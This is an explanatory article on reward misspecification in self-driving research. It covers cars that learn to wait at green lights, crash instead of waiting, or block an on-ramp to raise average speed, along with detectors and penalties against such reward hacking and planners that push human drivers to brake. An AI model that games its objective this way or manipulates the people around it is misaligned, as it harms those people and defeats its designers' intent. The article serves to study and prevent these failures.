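A car can learn to drive from a reward made up only of penalties if something outside the reward gets it moving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system by Lu and colleagues (2023) that penalizes only collisions and leaving the road. The car moves because its training also includes imitation of human drivers, and because the other vehicles in its simulator replay recorded trips without reacting, so they run into it if it stops. On a real street, most drivers would brake for the stopped car and be delayed.

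The more direct remedy is to reward progress, but this can again leave crashes penalized too lightly. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but a car that loses points for every moment without progress may drive into the obstacle, because a long enough wait loses more points than a collision. For example, if waiting loses 0.1 points a second and a crash loses 10, the car scores better by crashing than by waiting more than 100 seconds.

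Abouelazm and colleagues argue that adjusting the two weights may ease the conflict but won't remove it. They make three changes to the reward:

- The car loses points for getting dangerously close to a vehicle or obstacle, so the penalty starts before a collision.
- Progress ranks alongside this risk term. Methods based on ranked rules often put progress last, but in a weighted sum that could produce a car that never moves.
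- A drive that runs out of time ends without a penalty, so the car doesn't lose points for waiting while others cross an intersection.

In simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reward reduced collisions by an average of 21% compared with the baseline rewards, and the cars got farther along their routes. The reward doesn't cover yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks, which the team leaves to other work. The car can wait for a gap in traffic without losing points, but it has no separate incentive to let a pedestrian cross.

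### Waiting for the next red light

A car can also learn to stand still when it is rewarded for driving at the right speed. Roach, a driving program from 2021, is rewarded for matching a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. Jaeger and colleagues retrained it on a newer and harder set of CARLA routes and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

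The behaviour pays off as follows:

1. At a red light, the desired speed is zero. A car standing at the line matches it exactly and earns the full speed reward at every step.
2. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises, and a car that stays put earns less.
3. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the full reward soon returns.
4. Driving off can also earn the speed reward, but it exposes the car to a crash, which would end the drive and all further reward. Waiting carries no such risk.

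In an invented example, a car earns 1 point for each second at the desired speed, which is zero on red, and nothing for standing still on green. If the light is red for 50 seconds of every minute, a car that never moves earns 50 points a minute, while perfect driving earns 60. Suppose a crash forfeits the rest of the drive, worth 500 points, and later points count as much as earlier ones. A crash risk above 2% a minute then outweighs the extra 10 points from driving. A car early in training can easily exceed that risk, but once it drives well enough, moving off becomes the better choice.

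The real training runs followed a similar course. Jaeger and colleagues show the waiting in a model about a fifth of the way through training, and in many runs the car later stopped doing it. But trained cars still slowed down for green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached the light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. The researchers presume that it slowed to catch the next red, but caution about cross traffic could produce the same behaviour.

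The speed term was meant to make the car obey red lights, and it did. The mistake was to reward time spent at the light without limiting how often the car could receive that reward. On a street, the drivers behind the car would be stuck through repeated green lights.

Roach's reward could also hold up traffic during lane changes. The route planner picks the lane and the points where the car must change lanes, and the drive ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If another vehicle is coming up in the new lane, the car has to stop and wait for it, even on a highway. Jaeger and colleagues call this dangerous and disruptive to traffic, and they often saw the car collide with the other vehicle instead of stopping.

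### A reward with a fixed total

CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues built in response, earns reward only for completing its route. At each step t, the reward is

$$r_t=RC_t\times\prod p_t-T$$

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a lesser fault. Driving in the opposite lane, driving on the sidewalk, or exceeding the speed limit by 8 km/h reduces the reward to zero. Serious faults end the drive, and if the fault is a collision or running a red light, the car also loses T, which is 1 point.

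Under this formula, the car gets no points while it waits at a green light or at the red light that follows. The drive also ends if the car stands still for more than 90 seconds. The reward gives no extra points for finishing the route sooner, but the training algorithm discounts later points by 1% per step, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. A point that arrives 10 seconds later is therefore worth only about 37% as much, which gives the car an incentive to move.

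When a short forecast predicts a collision within one second, CaRL halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Without discounting, a car could stop, wait out this penalty and then finish its route for full reward.

Jaeger and colleagues tested the planner on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes with sudden hazards. Its main measure, the driving score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. The effect of the reward depended on the batch size, the number of simulated steps that training averages over before it adjusts the network:

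| Reward | Driving score, batches of 256 | Driving score, batches of 1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

When trained with larger batches, the Roach car learned to stand still on many routes because doing so earned good scores for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches reduce the random variation that might otherwise have broken this habit.

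With each reward at its better batch size, CaRL leads by only 38 to 34. Most of its eventual advantage came from scale. Larger batches let the team train on 300 million simulated steps, 30 times as many as earlier work, and the final car scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings. The final car also had fewer infractions for driving too slowly (1.71, compared with 7.12 for Roach) and fewer collisions with pedestrians (0.01, compared with 0.45). But it also had a wider view of the road, so the reward doesn't explain all of the improvement. PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still scored higher, at 73, although it receives information about each hazard that no real car would have.

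CaRL's reward removes the incentive to wait at a green light, but it still fails Knox and colleagues' preference check because it ranks a crash above staying parked. A car that crashes halfway along its route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the crash penalty, T, small so that a car early in training doesn't lose points for setting off.

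The researchers had to rebalance the reward for nuPlan, a simulator that uses recordings of real traffic. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finishes its route early can get no more reward. Their cars drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. To fix this, the researchers added a survival bonus, which makes up 60 of the 100 available points and accrues evenly until the scene ends or the car has a serious accident.

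The bonus reverses the ranking. A parked car now earns 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through both the scene and the route earns 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6. Setting out still earns more on average than parking if the car succeeds more than about 21% of the time, or roughly once for every four crashes, which is a very lenient standard. Over 1,118 scenes, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 90.6 when the other vehicles reacted. It beat the other learned planners in the main comparison, but the best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1, respectively.

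### From the simulator to the street

These results are weak evidence of how often a vehicle on real roads would stall. A company is unlikely to use a reward that only penalizes collisions, and many current systems learn to move by imitating human drivers before reinforcement learning begins. The habit of waiting at green lights also depended on CARLA's signal timing. If the greens were long and the reds short, waiting would lose much more reward.

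Performance can change sharply even between simulated towns. With Huang and colleagues' own reward, the car reached its destination on 57% of routes in the town where it trained, but on an average of 5.8% in four others. CaRL has an easier task than a real car because it receives the exact positions of everything around it, and its developers leave tests on real vehicles to future work. Its nuPlan results also can't show how it deals with people on foot, because the simulated pedestrians replay recorded movements and never step back or wait for the car, even in tests where the other vehicles react.

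Whenever an objective penalizes delay lightly and even a small risk heavily, a car scores better by stopping. A car that otherwise drives well might hesitate only in particular places, such as a busy junction or a lane half blocked by a van. Robotaxis do stop in traffic, but a stop alone doesn't show whether the objective, a prediction or a fallback rule caused it.

### The freezing robot problem

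A robot may also stop because it wrongly predicts what people will do. *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, analyses this *freezing robot problem* in robots moving through crowds. The robot is meant to reach a destination, but once the crowd is dense enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

The planner predicts each person's path as though the robot weren't there. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain those paths become, until people might be anywhere in the space ahead. More accurate predictions of each individual don't solve the problem, because a dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot. People get through such crowds because everyone gives way a little, which opens gaps as they approach. Trautman and Krause therefore modelled the robot and the pedestrians together,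 so that each path depended on the others. They evaluated the model on recordings of people entering and leaving a building, a very different setting from a road with fast vehicles.

Changing the reward doesn't solve this. In the invented crossing described earlier, a car would save 6 seconds by moving slowly through a group of people who would make room for it. The true chance of hitting someone is 1 in 100,000, but the software estimates 1 in 50. With a collision penalty of 1,000,000 points, the expected penalty appears to be 20,000 points, compared with 6 points gained for the time saved, so the car freezes.

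The designer could get the car moving by cutting the penalty below 300. But it would then also drive on when the risk of hitting someone really was 1 in 100, because the expected penalty would be less than 3 points. Correcting the risk prediction lets the car move through the group without making it more dangerous elsewhere. At the green light, the software already had the right information about the signal, so only a change to the reward could remove the incentive to wait.

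Better prediction is also risky, because a car that correctly predicts that people will step aside can make them do so every time.

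## A merging car that learns to block the ramp

A car that waits at a green light benefits itself by avoiding crashes and continuing to collect reward. A car can also stop because its reward counts other drivers. In one highway simulation, the reward depended on the average speed of all traffic, and a car on the on-ramp learned to stay stopped there because the highway moved faster without it.

### Four stand-ins for a short commute

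The result comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained networks on rewards they had deliberately made slightly wrong. Their traffic experiments used Flow, which adds trainable cars to the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front.

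A trained policy controls the remaining cars. For each one, it receives the position and speed of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind, and chooses an acceleration. The researchers used two stretches of highway. In the first, cars from an on-ramp merge into traffic on a straight road. In the second, four lanes narrow to two and then to one, and the policy controls between one and four cars among 10 to 20 simulated human drivers.

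The intended goal was short commutes with little acceleration, and the researchers call the reward for this goal the *true reward*. They trained on four proxies, each with a single fault, and repeated the training with networks of different sizes:

| Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Did the driving change suddenly as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
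| Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The weak acceleration penalty did no harm. Replacing commute time with average speed led the car to block the ramp, although this change looks just as harmless.

### Why the larger networks stopped

The car merged and slowed highway traffic slightly when a small neural network controlled it, but stopped on the ramp when a larger one did. Average speed then rose, because cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down to let anyone in. But the average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

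Past a certain network size, the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy kept improving. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing at a particular temperature. A designer who tested a series of small networks would have seen the cars merge properly, with no sign that the car would stop at the next size up. The researchers later used a tiny network, with a single hidden layer of four units, as their example of acceptable driving in this task.

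The researchers say network size matters because a larger network gives training a wider range of policies to search. Standing still is easy, so the difficulty may lie in discovering that it increases the reward. Stopping lowers the ramp car's own speed immediately, while the benefit is spread over cars along the highway, most of which the policy can't observe. This second explanation is a guess that the experiments don't test.

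Finer control had a similar effect. The researchers kept the network size fixed and rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. A better controller can therefore make the same flawed objective more harmful.

These experiments can't show how often a real driving reward would fail like this. The researchers picked the faults, used one traffic simulator, and controlled only a few cars among drivers who all follow the same formula. The simulation also omits human reactions, such as other drivers honking or a passenger complaining that the car has parked on a ramp. But the reward did take other drivers into account, which a selfish objective would not, and the cars trained on it still left one group of those drivers stranded.

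### Twenty-one cars and two averages

An invented example shows how the average hides this. Twenty highway cars each have 2,200 metres to travel, and one ramp car has 1,500. If the ramp car stops, it eventually gets through, but its whole journey takes 600 seconds.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed of each highway car | 22 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
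| **Mean speed** | **21.7 m/s** | **23.8 m/s** |
| Journey of each highway car | 100 s | 88 s |
| Journey of the ramp car | 100 s | 600 s |
| **Mean journey** | **100 s** | **112 s** |

Stopping on the ramp can raise the cars' mean speed even though it lengthens their mean journey time. Each highway car gains 3 m/s when the ramp car stops, while the ramp car loses 15 m/s, so the mean speed rises whenever there are more than five highway cars for each car on the ramp. A stopped car can't go any slower, so a second minute of waiting lowers the mean speed no more than the first did, but the car's journey time keeps growing for as long as it waits.

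That makes commute time the better measure, but a car that minimizes the mean commute can still sacrifice the ramp driver. The stop saves each highway driver 12 seconds, or 240 seconds in total, so the mean gets worse only if the ramp driver's journey takes more than 340 seconds, 240 longer than if she had merged. If it takes 300 seconds, the mean is 98 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for merging. A car trained on the *true* reward would therefore also block the ramp, if it could free itself in time.

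The more cars there are on the highway, the longer she can wait while blocking still lowers the mean commute. With 100 highway cars, the total saving is 1,200 seconds, so blocking would lower the mean even if it added nearly 20 minutes to her journey.

Blocking the ramp could be defended because drivers as a group lose less time, and because many highways already have ramp meters, traffic lights that hold cars back to keep the main road moving. But a ramp meter spreads the delay among everyone who uses the ramp. The average delay is the same whether one person loses 240 seconds or 20 people lose 12 seconds each, so a designer who thinks the difference matters has to write it into the objective.

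Designers can square each journey time before averaging, so that long journeys count for more. In the example, blocking would then stop improving the reward once the ramp driver's journey exceeded about 235 seconds, instead of 340. Alternatively, designers can set a hard limit on any one driver's wait. Either choice requires somebody to decide how much delay one driver should bear for the others. Using the plain average settles this too, but without anyone having to discuss it.

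### Detecting the switch

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt checked whether the proxy and the true reward move together by calculating their correlation over 30 simulated runs, once for a network at the start of training and once for the version with the highest proxy reward. Of the settings they checked, only the merge with speed in place of commute time had a negative correlation. A designer who ran this check would have seen a warning sign there. In the other settings, the correlation was positive, often strongly, but reward hacking still occurred, so a good correlation does not prove that a proxy is safe to optimize.

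The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by their actions, without using the true reward, which could help where nobody measures it regularly. They assembled 23 policies for the merging task with the speed-based proxy. One researcher labelled 7 of them problematic and 16 acceptable by comparing their true rewards, and left out ambiguous cases. The labels are relative, so 7 out of 23 isn't an estimate of how often training goes wrong.

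Each detector starts with a trusted policy that people have judged acceptable. It runs the unknown policy five times and, at every tenth step, compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions in the same situation. It then combines the differences into a suspicion score.

The researchers graded the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and one that guesses gets 50%.

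The three detectors scored 52.7%, 55.4% and 71.4% on this task. Pairing each of the 7 problematic policies with each of the 16 acceptable ones gives 112 pairs. The weakest detector ranked about 59 of them correctly, about three more than expected from guessing, and the best ranked about 80. The detectors did better on some other tasks, reaching 88.9% on the bottleneck, but none was reliable on every task.

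This is a poor result, because any human observer would spot the behaviour within a minute. A designer who recorded how long each car spent on the ramp would not have needed a detector. But the designer would have to know in advance that ramp delays were worth recording, and a designer who knew that would probably have included them in the reward.

### Keeping the car close to ordinary driving

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic when people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this observation to define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A measure is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

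This test is stricter than the one by Skalse and colleagues because the optimized car has to end up worse than the ordinary driver it was meant to improve on. Under their test, almost every proxy is hackable, because it only takes one possible switch between two policies that improves the proxy score but worsens the true objective.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed correlates positively with the true reward in the merging simulation when the base policy imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found a negative correlation, but they compared whole runs by networks in training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving. In ordinary traffic, a jam lowers speeds and lengthens commutes, but when runs differ mainly in whether the ramp car merges, speed and commute time can rise together.

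To keep the proxy reliable, the team subtracts a penalty when the trained policy drifts away from the base policy. They compare *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Their measure of the difference, the chi-squared divergence, is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1$$

where μ₀ is the occupancy of the base policy and μ_π that of the trained one. Dividing by μ₀ makes rare behaviour expensive. Suppose that a human-like driver is stopped on the ramp in 0.1% of moments, and ignore all other differences. A policy that doubles this to 0.2% has a divergence of 0.001. A policy that spends half its time stopped there has a divergence of about 249. The penalty uses the square root, which rises from about 0.03 to 15.8.

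The team proved that this penalty limits the damage. If R is the true reward, R̃ the proxy, r their correlation and σ the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy π₀, then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in the true reward, which is what the designer wants, and the right side contains only quantities that the designer can estimate. If the correlation is 0.6, the policy improves the proxy by 2 standard deviations, and the square root of the divergence is 2.2, then the true reward must improve by at least 0.4 standard deviations. If the square root of the divergence is above 2.5, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The proof assumes that the trained car never enters a situation that the base policy never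 reaches, and it doesn't show that training will find an improvement.

In the merging simulation, the penalty worked well. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---:|
| Imitation of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
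| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty for departing from ordinary driving, the result was about 25 times worse than imitation. The stopped car also held up the cars behind it on the ramp. Every network in this experiment began as a copy of the human-like driver, so starting with imitation learning did not prevent the failure. The penalty had to continue throughout training.

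These figures are less impressive for two reasons. The researchers tuned the training so that reward hacking would occur without a penalty. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it makes the unpenalized result a poor guide to how common the problem is. They also report each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't measure.

The penalty protects the ramp driver only because people hardly ever stop indefinitely on ramps. It does not account for her time. Where ordinary drivers routinely inconvenience someone, for example by failing to stop for a person waiting to cross, a car incurs no penalty for copying them.

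### Preparing for the worst proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from the same definition but doesn't rely on one proxy. A designer who knows only the proxy's correlation *r* with the true reward can't tell which of many possible rewards is the true one. The paper's *max-min* method considers all of them, finds the one on which the current policy does worst, and trains the policy to do better on it. A second version, *linear max-min*, considers only weighted sums of known quantities, which rules out bizarre rewards and lets the designer see which weights cause the policy's poor performance.

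In the merging task, the proxy combined speed, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front) with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward replaced speed with commute time. Liu and colleagues report these true rewards, on a different scale from the earlier paper's:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---:|
| Imitation of human driving | −1,004 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | −666 |
| Max-min | −750 |
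| Linear max-min | −675 |

The older penalty did slightly better on commute time, but the newer methods are meant to help when the true reward is something else. Among weighted sums of commute time, acceleration and headway, the older penalty's worst-case score was −0.83, compared with −0.12 for linear max-min and −0.06 for max-min. Human-like driving scores 0 on this scale, so no method in this test was guaranteed to beat an ordinary driver under every reward it had to allow for.

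For the max-min policy, nearly all the weight in that worst case was on headway. A designer could respond by examining how closely the cars follow one another, which makes this more useful than a score alone.

The method's performance depends heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Max-min beat imitation when r was 0.3 or 0.4. It did worse than imitation at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with true rewards between −1,034 and −1,428. Those policies meet the definition of reward hacking, which the method was designed to prevent. The researchers chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case result, without consulting the true reward, and the choice worked here. It is unknown whether it would work on a road with more kinds of users.

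Both papers include average commute in the true reward, so neither addresses the example with 20 highway cars. If a car blocked the ramp for 200 seconds and the average commute improved, that would count as a success in both.

### Paying cars to keep the ramp moving

A more direct fix is to include the missing delays in the reward. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) does part of this for a system in which a roadside unit collects information from vehicles and shares it with automated cars. Each one receives the average speed and density of traffic on the highway before the merge, in the merging zone and on the ramp. It can accelerate, change lanes or adjust its gap to the car in front. Cars on the highway can therefore help make room, which the earlier ramp car could not arrange by itself.

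The reward is a weighted sum of six terms, for efficiency, safety, comfort, queues, deadlock and lane changes. Two of them bear directly on the blocked ramp. The queue term is

$$r_q=-\log_{10}(Q_p+Q_a)$$

where Q_p is the queue on the highway before the merge and Q_a the queue in the acceleration lane, the strip beside the highway where cars get up to speed. The deadlock term penalizes a car for staying in that lane:

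$$r_d=-\exp\left(-\frac{(x-L)^2}{10L}\right)$$

where x is the car's position and L the length of the lane. In a lane of 100 metres, the penalty is almost zero at the start, 0.08 halfway along, 0.90 with 10 metres left and 1 at the end. A car that stops at the end loses points at every step, ten times a second.

Both terms would discourage a car from parking in the acceleration lane, but they have gaps. The queue term leaves out cars waiting farther back on the ramp, although the roadside unit reports how dense the traffic is there. The logarithm also makes each extra car add less to the penalty than the one before. Ibork and colleagues then compress every term so that none dominates. After that, a queue of 10 cars gives a penalty of 0.76 and a queue of 20 gives 0.86, only 0.10 more.

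The deadlock penalty at each step depends on where the car is, not on how long it has been there. The total grows while the car waits, but training discounts later rewards by 0.5% per step, so a penalty one minute ahead counts for only about 5% of its full value. As a result, the discounted penalty for stopping at the end of the lane is barely larger for an hour's wait than for a minute's. A car that stops on the ramp before reaching the acceleration lane avoids the deadlock penalty. It still loses points because the efficiency term compares its own speed with the speed limit, which gives it an incentive to keep moving that a term based on the average speed of all traffic would not.

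In simulation, the share of ramp cars that merged without crashing or stopping rose from 16% when 5% of vehicles were automated to 51% at 20% and 93% at 60%. Ibork and colleagues compared the system with three other merging methods, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the queue and deadlock terms. At the 60% level, 2.7% of the automated cars collided with another vehicle, far too many for a real highway. A method that only adjusted gaps had almost no collisions, but only 59% of ramp cars merged successfully and average speed was less than half as high.

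The success rate is a fairer measure than average speed because each ramp car counts once, no matter how many cars are on the highway. But the team still measures efficiency by the average speed of all vehicles, and none of its measures records how long an individual driver waits. In the simulation, 900 cars an hour enter from the ramp, so a success rate of 93% means that about 60 of them crash or stop, and a driver who stops for five seconds counts the same as one who stops for ten minutes.

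## Rewards that count only the car's own trip

The reward that led a car to block the ramp at least included other drivers' speed, but most driving rewards include other people only as obstacles to avoid. A less capable car trained on such a reward mostly keeps away from people, while a more capable one can predict how they will react to it, and its reward doesn't account for any harm or inconvenience this reaction causes them.

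### Planning on another driver's brakes

An ordinary planner predicts where nearby cars will go and stays out of their way. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) argue in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that this is physically safe but makes the car defensive and hard for others to read. In dense traffic, the car may wait indefinitely to merge, like the robot that froze in a crowd.

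Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that treats a human driver's next move as a response to its own. The method places one optimization inside another:

1. The researchers first estimate what a human driver wants. They use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from people's driving to a reward function, R_H, that would explain it.
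2. For each plan u_R that the car could follow from the current situation x₀, the planner calculates the human's best reply:

$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

3. The planner scores each plan with the car's own reward, R_R, on the assumption that the human will reply in this way, and picks the best:

$$\max_{u_R}R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big)$$

The other driver's reward appears only in the inner step, so the planner uses its estimate of what she wants only to predict her actions.

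The planner influenced other drivers in several ways. It merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, or just to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes so that she would switch to a third, and at a junction it backed up slightly so that she would go first. A user study suggested that the car could get real people to respond as intended.

The researchers specified some of these effects but did not program any of the methods. When they wanted the human driver to change lanes or go first, they made that result part of the car's goal, and the optimization produced the blocking and the reversing. When the car cut in to save time, its goal covered only its own progress, and making the other driver brake was a means to that goal.

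An invented merge shows the incentive. A car can cut in ahead of a driver, who then has to brake, or wait and merge behind her:

| | Car's delay | Other driver's delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cut in ahead | 1 s | 5 s |
| Merge behind | 4 s | 0 s |

If the planner treats the other driver as a moving obstacle, it predicts that cutting in ahead of her would cause a collision, so it merges behind her. If it predicts that she will brake, it cuts in and saves 3 seconds. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the same contrast on a poster.

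The car saves time only if she brakes. Suppose each second is worth 1 point, a collision loses 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that she is looking at her phone and won't brake. The expected penalty for cutting in is 10 points, so merging behind her is better. But a planner that treats her predicted reply as certain gives a collision zero probability, so even a penalty of 1,000,000 would not stop it from cutting in. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) make this objection to planners that treat others' reactions as known, and warn that overconfidence can make them aggressive and dangerous.

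Influencing other drivers isn't wrong in itself. People do it whenever they edge into a lane so that someone lets them in. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter from the US National Academies, uses this example to introduce planners designed to guide people toward safer outcomes. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies the idea to traffic flow.

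It can be hard to tell help from interference. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car tests how fast a nearby human driver wants to go. If she seems to want to go fast (above 23 metres per second in the paper's example), the car guides her toward the widest gap in the next lane, then brakes in front of her so that she moves over. The paper describes this as helping her merge. She might have preferred to be left alone, and whether the manoeuvre serves her depends on what the designers put in the car's reward.

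### An angle between selfish and altruistic

One remedy is to give the other driver's interests some weight in the outer step too. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (*Courteous Autonomous Cars*, 2018) add a courtesy term to the planner's objective that penalises the car for the extra inconvenience its behaviour causes another driver. They also find that courtesy helps explain how people drive in recordings of real traffic.

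Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, which describes how someone divides rewards between themselves and another person. It is an angle, φ, and a driver's utility is

$$g=\cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{own}}+\sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only her own reward. At 45° she is prosocial and counts her own and the other person's rewards equally, and at 90° she is altruistic and counts only the other person's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other person's loss.

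In the invented merge, let each second of delay be worth −1. At φ = 0, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0:

- cut in ahead: 1 × (−1) + 0 × (−5) = −1
- merge behind: 1 × (−4) + 0 × 0 = −4

The car cuts in. At φ = 45°, both the cosine and the sine are about 0.707:

- cut in ahead: 0.707 × (−1) + 0.707 × (−5) = −4.24
- merge behind: 0.707 × (−4) + 0.707 × 0 = −2.83

The car now merges behind the other driver. It switches at about 31°, where a second of the other driver's time is worth 0.6 of a second of the car's own. The angle is just another exchange rate, but a designer can easily explain it to a passenger or a regulator.

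Schwarting and colleagues use the angle mainly to predict what people will do. Their software calculates the path a driver would choose at each possible angle, compares these paths with her actual path, and picks the angle that fits best. If an oncoming driver seems prosocial, the software predicts that she will slow down and the car can turn left across her path, but if she seems egoistic, the car waits.

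They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on a Los Angeles highway. Compared with predicting each driver separately, assuming that every driver was selfish reduced the squared error in position by about 5%, using the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the assumption that drivers are selfish. This is decent evidence that the formula describes how people merge, but it doesn't show that a car using the formula would treat people well.

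### A hundred merges at each angle

Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, tested what happens when a merging car's reward leaves out the surrounding drivers. The simulated car enters a ramp at 13 metres per second and has to join a highway where traffic travels at about 26. A quarter of the drivers in the nearest lane won't cooperate. The reward contains one utility for the car and one for the two drivers who will be directly ahead of and behind it:

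$$U_{\text{own}}=\tfrac{1}{13}V+\tfrac{4}{13}\min(V_{\text{ahead}}-V,\,0)$$

$$U_{\text{others}}=\tfrac{15}{389}G-\tfrac{6}{13}D+\tfrac{8}{13}\min(V-V_{\text{behind}},\,0)$$

V is the car's speed, G the size of the gap it picks, and D its distance from the middle of that gap. The car's own utility rises with its speed but falls if it is faster than the driver ahead. The other drivers' utility rises with the size of the gap and falls if the car merges off-centre or more slowly than the driver behind, who would have to brake. The reward weights the car's utility by the cosine of φ and the other drivers' by the sine, as above, and a crash scores −20 at any angle.

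Poots ran 100 merges in medium traffic at each of three angles:

| | φ = 0° | φ = 45° | φ = 90° |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges in which someone braked hard | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Under 10 s from hitting, or being hit by, a neighbour at current speeds | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Poorly placed in the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average merging speed | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The egoistic car's collision record was almost as good as the prosocial one's, but the other rows show that it pulled out in front of faster cars and squeezed into the wrong part of the gap. Poots concludes that a car trained without regard for surrounding drivers may have few collisions and still not be acceptable, or safe, on a real road. The samples are small, so the difference of nine to two in hard braking could be partly luck, but the egoistic car also did worse on gap placement, by 19 to 6.

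The egoistic car was also the slowest, even though its reward gave points only for speed. The likely reason is that each metre per second above the speed of the car ahead loses four times as many points as a metre per second of speed earns, so merging slowly is the safe choice. Only the other drivers' utility discourages merging more slowly than the car behind. Including that driver's utility in the reward made the car faster as well as more considerate.

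The altruistic car did badly too. In four of its seven hard-braking merges, it had to brake hard itself, because its reward no longer included any penalty for closing in on the car ahead. Braking hard does not help the drivers behind it. The car also had the worst gap placement, even though its reward was designed to benefit other drivers. One reason may be that the reward ignores the car's position when there are more than 40 metres of space both ahead and behind.

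The angle only partly determines the weights. At 45°, the two utilities count equally, but each metre per second by which the car is slower than the driver behind lowers the reward eight times as much as a metre per second of its own speed raises it. A designer could keep the angle at 45° and still make the car far more selfish by shrinking the fractions in the second formula.

### Practice against copies of itself

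A car may be able to learn to get along with others without being rewarded for it. In *self-play*, a program trains against copies of itself, so a car that barges in keeps meeting cars that barge in too. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple tried this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km, the computing cost under $8,000.

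One network drives everybody. Each road user gets 1 point for reaching its goal and for each waypoint on the way, plus small amounts for keeping up its speed and staying centred and aligned in its lane. It loses points for:

- collisions, with a larger penalty at higher speed
- leaving the road
- crossing a stop line on red
- uncomfortable acceleration or jerk
- reversing
- each moment spent moving, which favours shorter trips

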